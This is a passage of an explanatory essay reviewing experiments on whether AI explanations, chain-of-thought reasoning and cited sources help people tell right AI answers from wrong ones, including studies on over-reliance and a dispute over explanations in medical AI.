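| Right answers accepted, out of 50 | 30 | 40 |
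| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |

The explanations led this person to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. A survey would probably show more trust, but the person's decisions were no better.

With a more accurate model, the same effect can look like an improvement. If 80 of the 100 answers were right, and the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers both rose by the same 20 percentage points, correct decisions would rise from 60 to 72. But the person would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have produced 80 correct decisions.

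Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by results that nobody could have known in advance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would rather ask whether people defer to whoever is more likely to be right. That judges people more fairly, but an experimenter still has to count the wrong answers people accepted to find out what effect an explanation had.

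### Experiments with people and models

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could have improved people's accuracy just by persuading them to defer to the AI more often.

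Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

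On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer and logic, explaining only the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. For books, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves. For the reviews, explanations written by a person were not significantly better than those generated by software, so poor explanation software was probably not the main problem.

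A model simple enough to read may not help people spot its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but made the same predictions.

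People who saw how the two-fact model worked were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment in the first experiment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the amount added per bathroom on the screen corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices and got the same result.

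The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. People were also better at correcting the mistakes when they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model.

These were members of the public, but specialists can misread explanations too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and an additive model, and surveyed 197 others. Many trusted the tools but could not accurately describe what the charts showed. Some used the charts to justify a model they should have questioned.

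In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and increase it when the person was. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference on average, though that average could include some explanations that help a great deal and others that do harm.

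### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often have a good reason for ignoring an explanation. Someone who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes about as much effort as the task, many people will just accept the answer. A simplified version of their argument is that checking is worthwhile when

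chance that the answer is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > effort of checking

Researchers tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the exit it named, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. They could reject a wrong answer by spotting where the path crossed the wall, without solving the maze.

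On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce over-reliance. It did on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and took much longer to solve. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow, and people given them accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

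People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer to a maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents at the higher reward and a fifth of a cent at the lower.

Fok and Weld applied a similar idea to earlier experiments. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. In a trusted article about Einstein, for example, a highlighted sentence that gives his birthplace confirms the answer "Ulm". But highlighted praise in a film review does not confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

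Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well without the explanations. The pattern supports their theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but the support would be stronger if someone had classified the explanations without knowing the results.

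The theory also implies that an explanation's form matters. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is nearest, highlighting a path to one barely helps, because the reader still has to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to all three would help. Some explanations can also confirm an answer but not refute it, since a bad path doesn't prove that a maze has no way out.

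On this account, an unfaithful explanation can still help with a single decision, just as people can check the factors of 8051 however a model found them. A faithful explanation, such as a list of a large model's weights, may be useless for checking. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer who wants to know how the model will behave next time.

A pupil's working saves the most effort for a teacher who knows the rules but would take a long time to solve the problem. Someone who has never learned long multiplication cannot see that a pupil forgot to carry a 1, however neatly the pupil set out the steps. A teacher who can do the sum instantly hardly needs the steps to mark the answer. Users of AI models often ask for help because they don't know the subject, which puts many of them in the position of someone marking long multiplication without having learned it.

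### Showing people a language model's reasoning

Language models usually give reasons along with their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself. The results for links and contradictions fit the account based on the effort of checking, because a reader can follow a link or notice a contradiction without already knowing the answer.

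Many models also produce a chain of thought, which may leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing the chain of thought helps people judge answers when they can follow the subject but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. They showed school leavers eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each group had about 25 people.

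| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures for the full reasoning are more encouraging, since people accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument led people to accept more right and wrong answers. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but the groups were so small that the seven-point difference could be chance.

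People most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the full reasoning lowest.

Showing the AI's reasoning did more harm in an experiment where people knew something the AI did not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job candidates an employer would hire. At first, people and the AI had the same scores for each candidate's education and experience. Later, people also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

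Even so, people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often. With the extra score available, agreement was 77.3% with no reasoning shown, 81.3% with a short version and 81.7% with a long one. The extra score improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. These effects are small but still worrying, because people had made their own decision before seeing the AI's and had been told exactly what the AI was missing.

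In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people could find a mistake in the reasoning itself. They planted one mistake in some of GPT-5's solutions and showed 50 people the solutions in six different layouts. With plain step-by-step text, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported a mistake in 7.7% of sound solutions. With the most popular layout, which set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and reported a mistake in 19.2% of sound solutions.

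Each of these percentages comes from at most 50 judgements, and a single planted mistake may be easier to find than the mistakes models make on their own. But other studies have also found that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some saw ordinary reasoning, and others saw a version about three times as long, divided into labelled, self-contained steps. Those who saw the labelled version rated it easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of the answers correctly, against 68% for those who saw ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant.

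People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said that long chains of thought were repetitive and hard to follow, and some searched the web to check individual steps. How the reasoning is laid out may make little difference on easy questions. In *ReTrace* (2025), accuracy was high whether people saw the raw reasoning or diagrams of it, which the researchers attributed to the answers being easy to verify.

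To learn whether users can find faults in a model's reasoning, researchers need to test them, not just ask whether they trust it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who miss a flaw have less reason for distrust.

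### The dispute in medicine

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods give doctors false reassurance about individual patients. A heat map may highlight the part of a chest X-ray that contains signs of pneumonia, but that part also contains normal anatomy. The map doesn't show which of these the model used, and a doctor is likely to assume it used the signs of pneumonia.

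They wanted hospitals to put thorough validation first, by testing models on many kinds of patients and in different places. This is close to London's view that a good record matters more than an explanation. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults in a model.

Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explanations out of medical AI would threaten basic values of medical ethics, including patients' right to make informed choices. It is hard for a patient to agree to treatment based on a recommendation that the doctor cannot explain. This is a strong argument for giving patients reasons, but a heat map that misrepresents how the model reached its recommendation would not make their consent better informed.

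Another reply is that validation measures a model's average performance, while a doctor has to treat one patient. Explanations can expose an obvious mistake in a particular case. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung, which should make any doctor suspicious. But they expect such cases to be rare, because a model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible. It can also be right when its explanation looks wrong, so a doctor who rejects the answer may be making a mistake.

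A doctor may also know something that the model doesn't, such as how a patient looked that morning. If an explanation lists the facts the model used, the doctor might notice that this one is missing. The hiring experiment suggests that explanations could also have the opposite effect, because people who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of what only they knew. Those people weren't doctors, and Chen and colleagues point out that experts might be either more confident in their own knowledge or more impressed by an AI that uses their field's technical language.

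Evidence from doctors is more mixed than either side's argument suggests. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answers. The passages are evidence for the AI's answer, not an account of how the AI reached it, so Fok and Weld would expect this kind of explanation to help.

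The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what the doctors did when they disagreed with the AI and one of the two was right.

| | Doctor thought a citation supported the AI | Doctor thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
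| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

The citations seem to have helped in most cases, but when the doctors thought a citation supported a wrong answer from the AI, they gave up a right answer 15 times out of 23. That is a small sample, and the table doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. A doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

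The study's counts also imply that the AI answered 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%) correctly. The doctors would therefore have scored higher by accepting every answer, which matches the general pattern in the meta-analysis. Few hospitals would make that a rule based on multiple-choice questions, and doctors are responsible for the cases the AI gets wrong.

Both sides of the dispute want models validated, so they mainly disagree about what a doctor should see next to the answer. An experiment could help settle this by giving some doctors only the answer and others the answer with an explanation, then counting the right and wrong answers each group accepts. All the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study saw citations, so nobody knows how much they would have improved with the answer alone.
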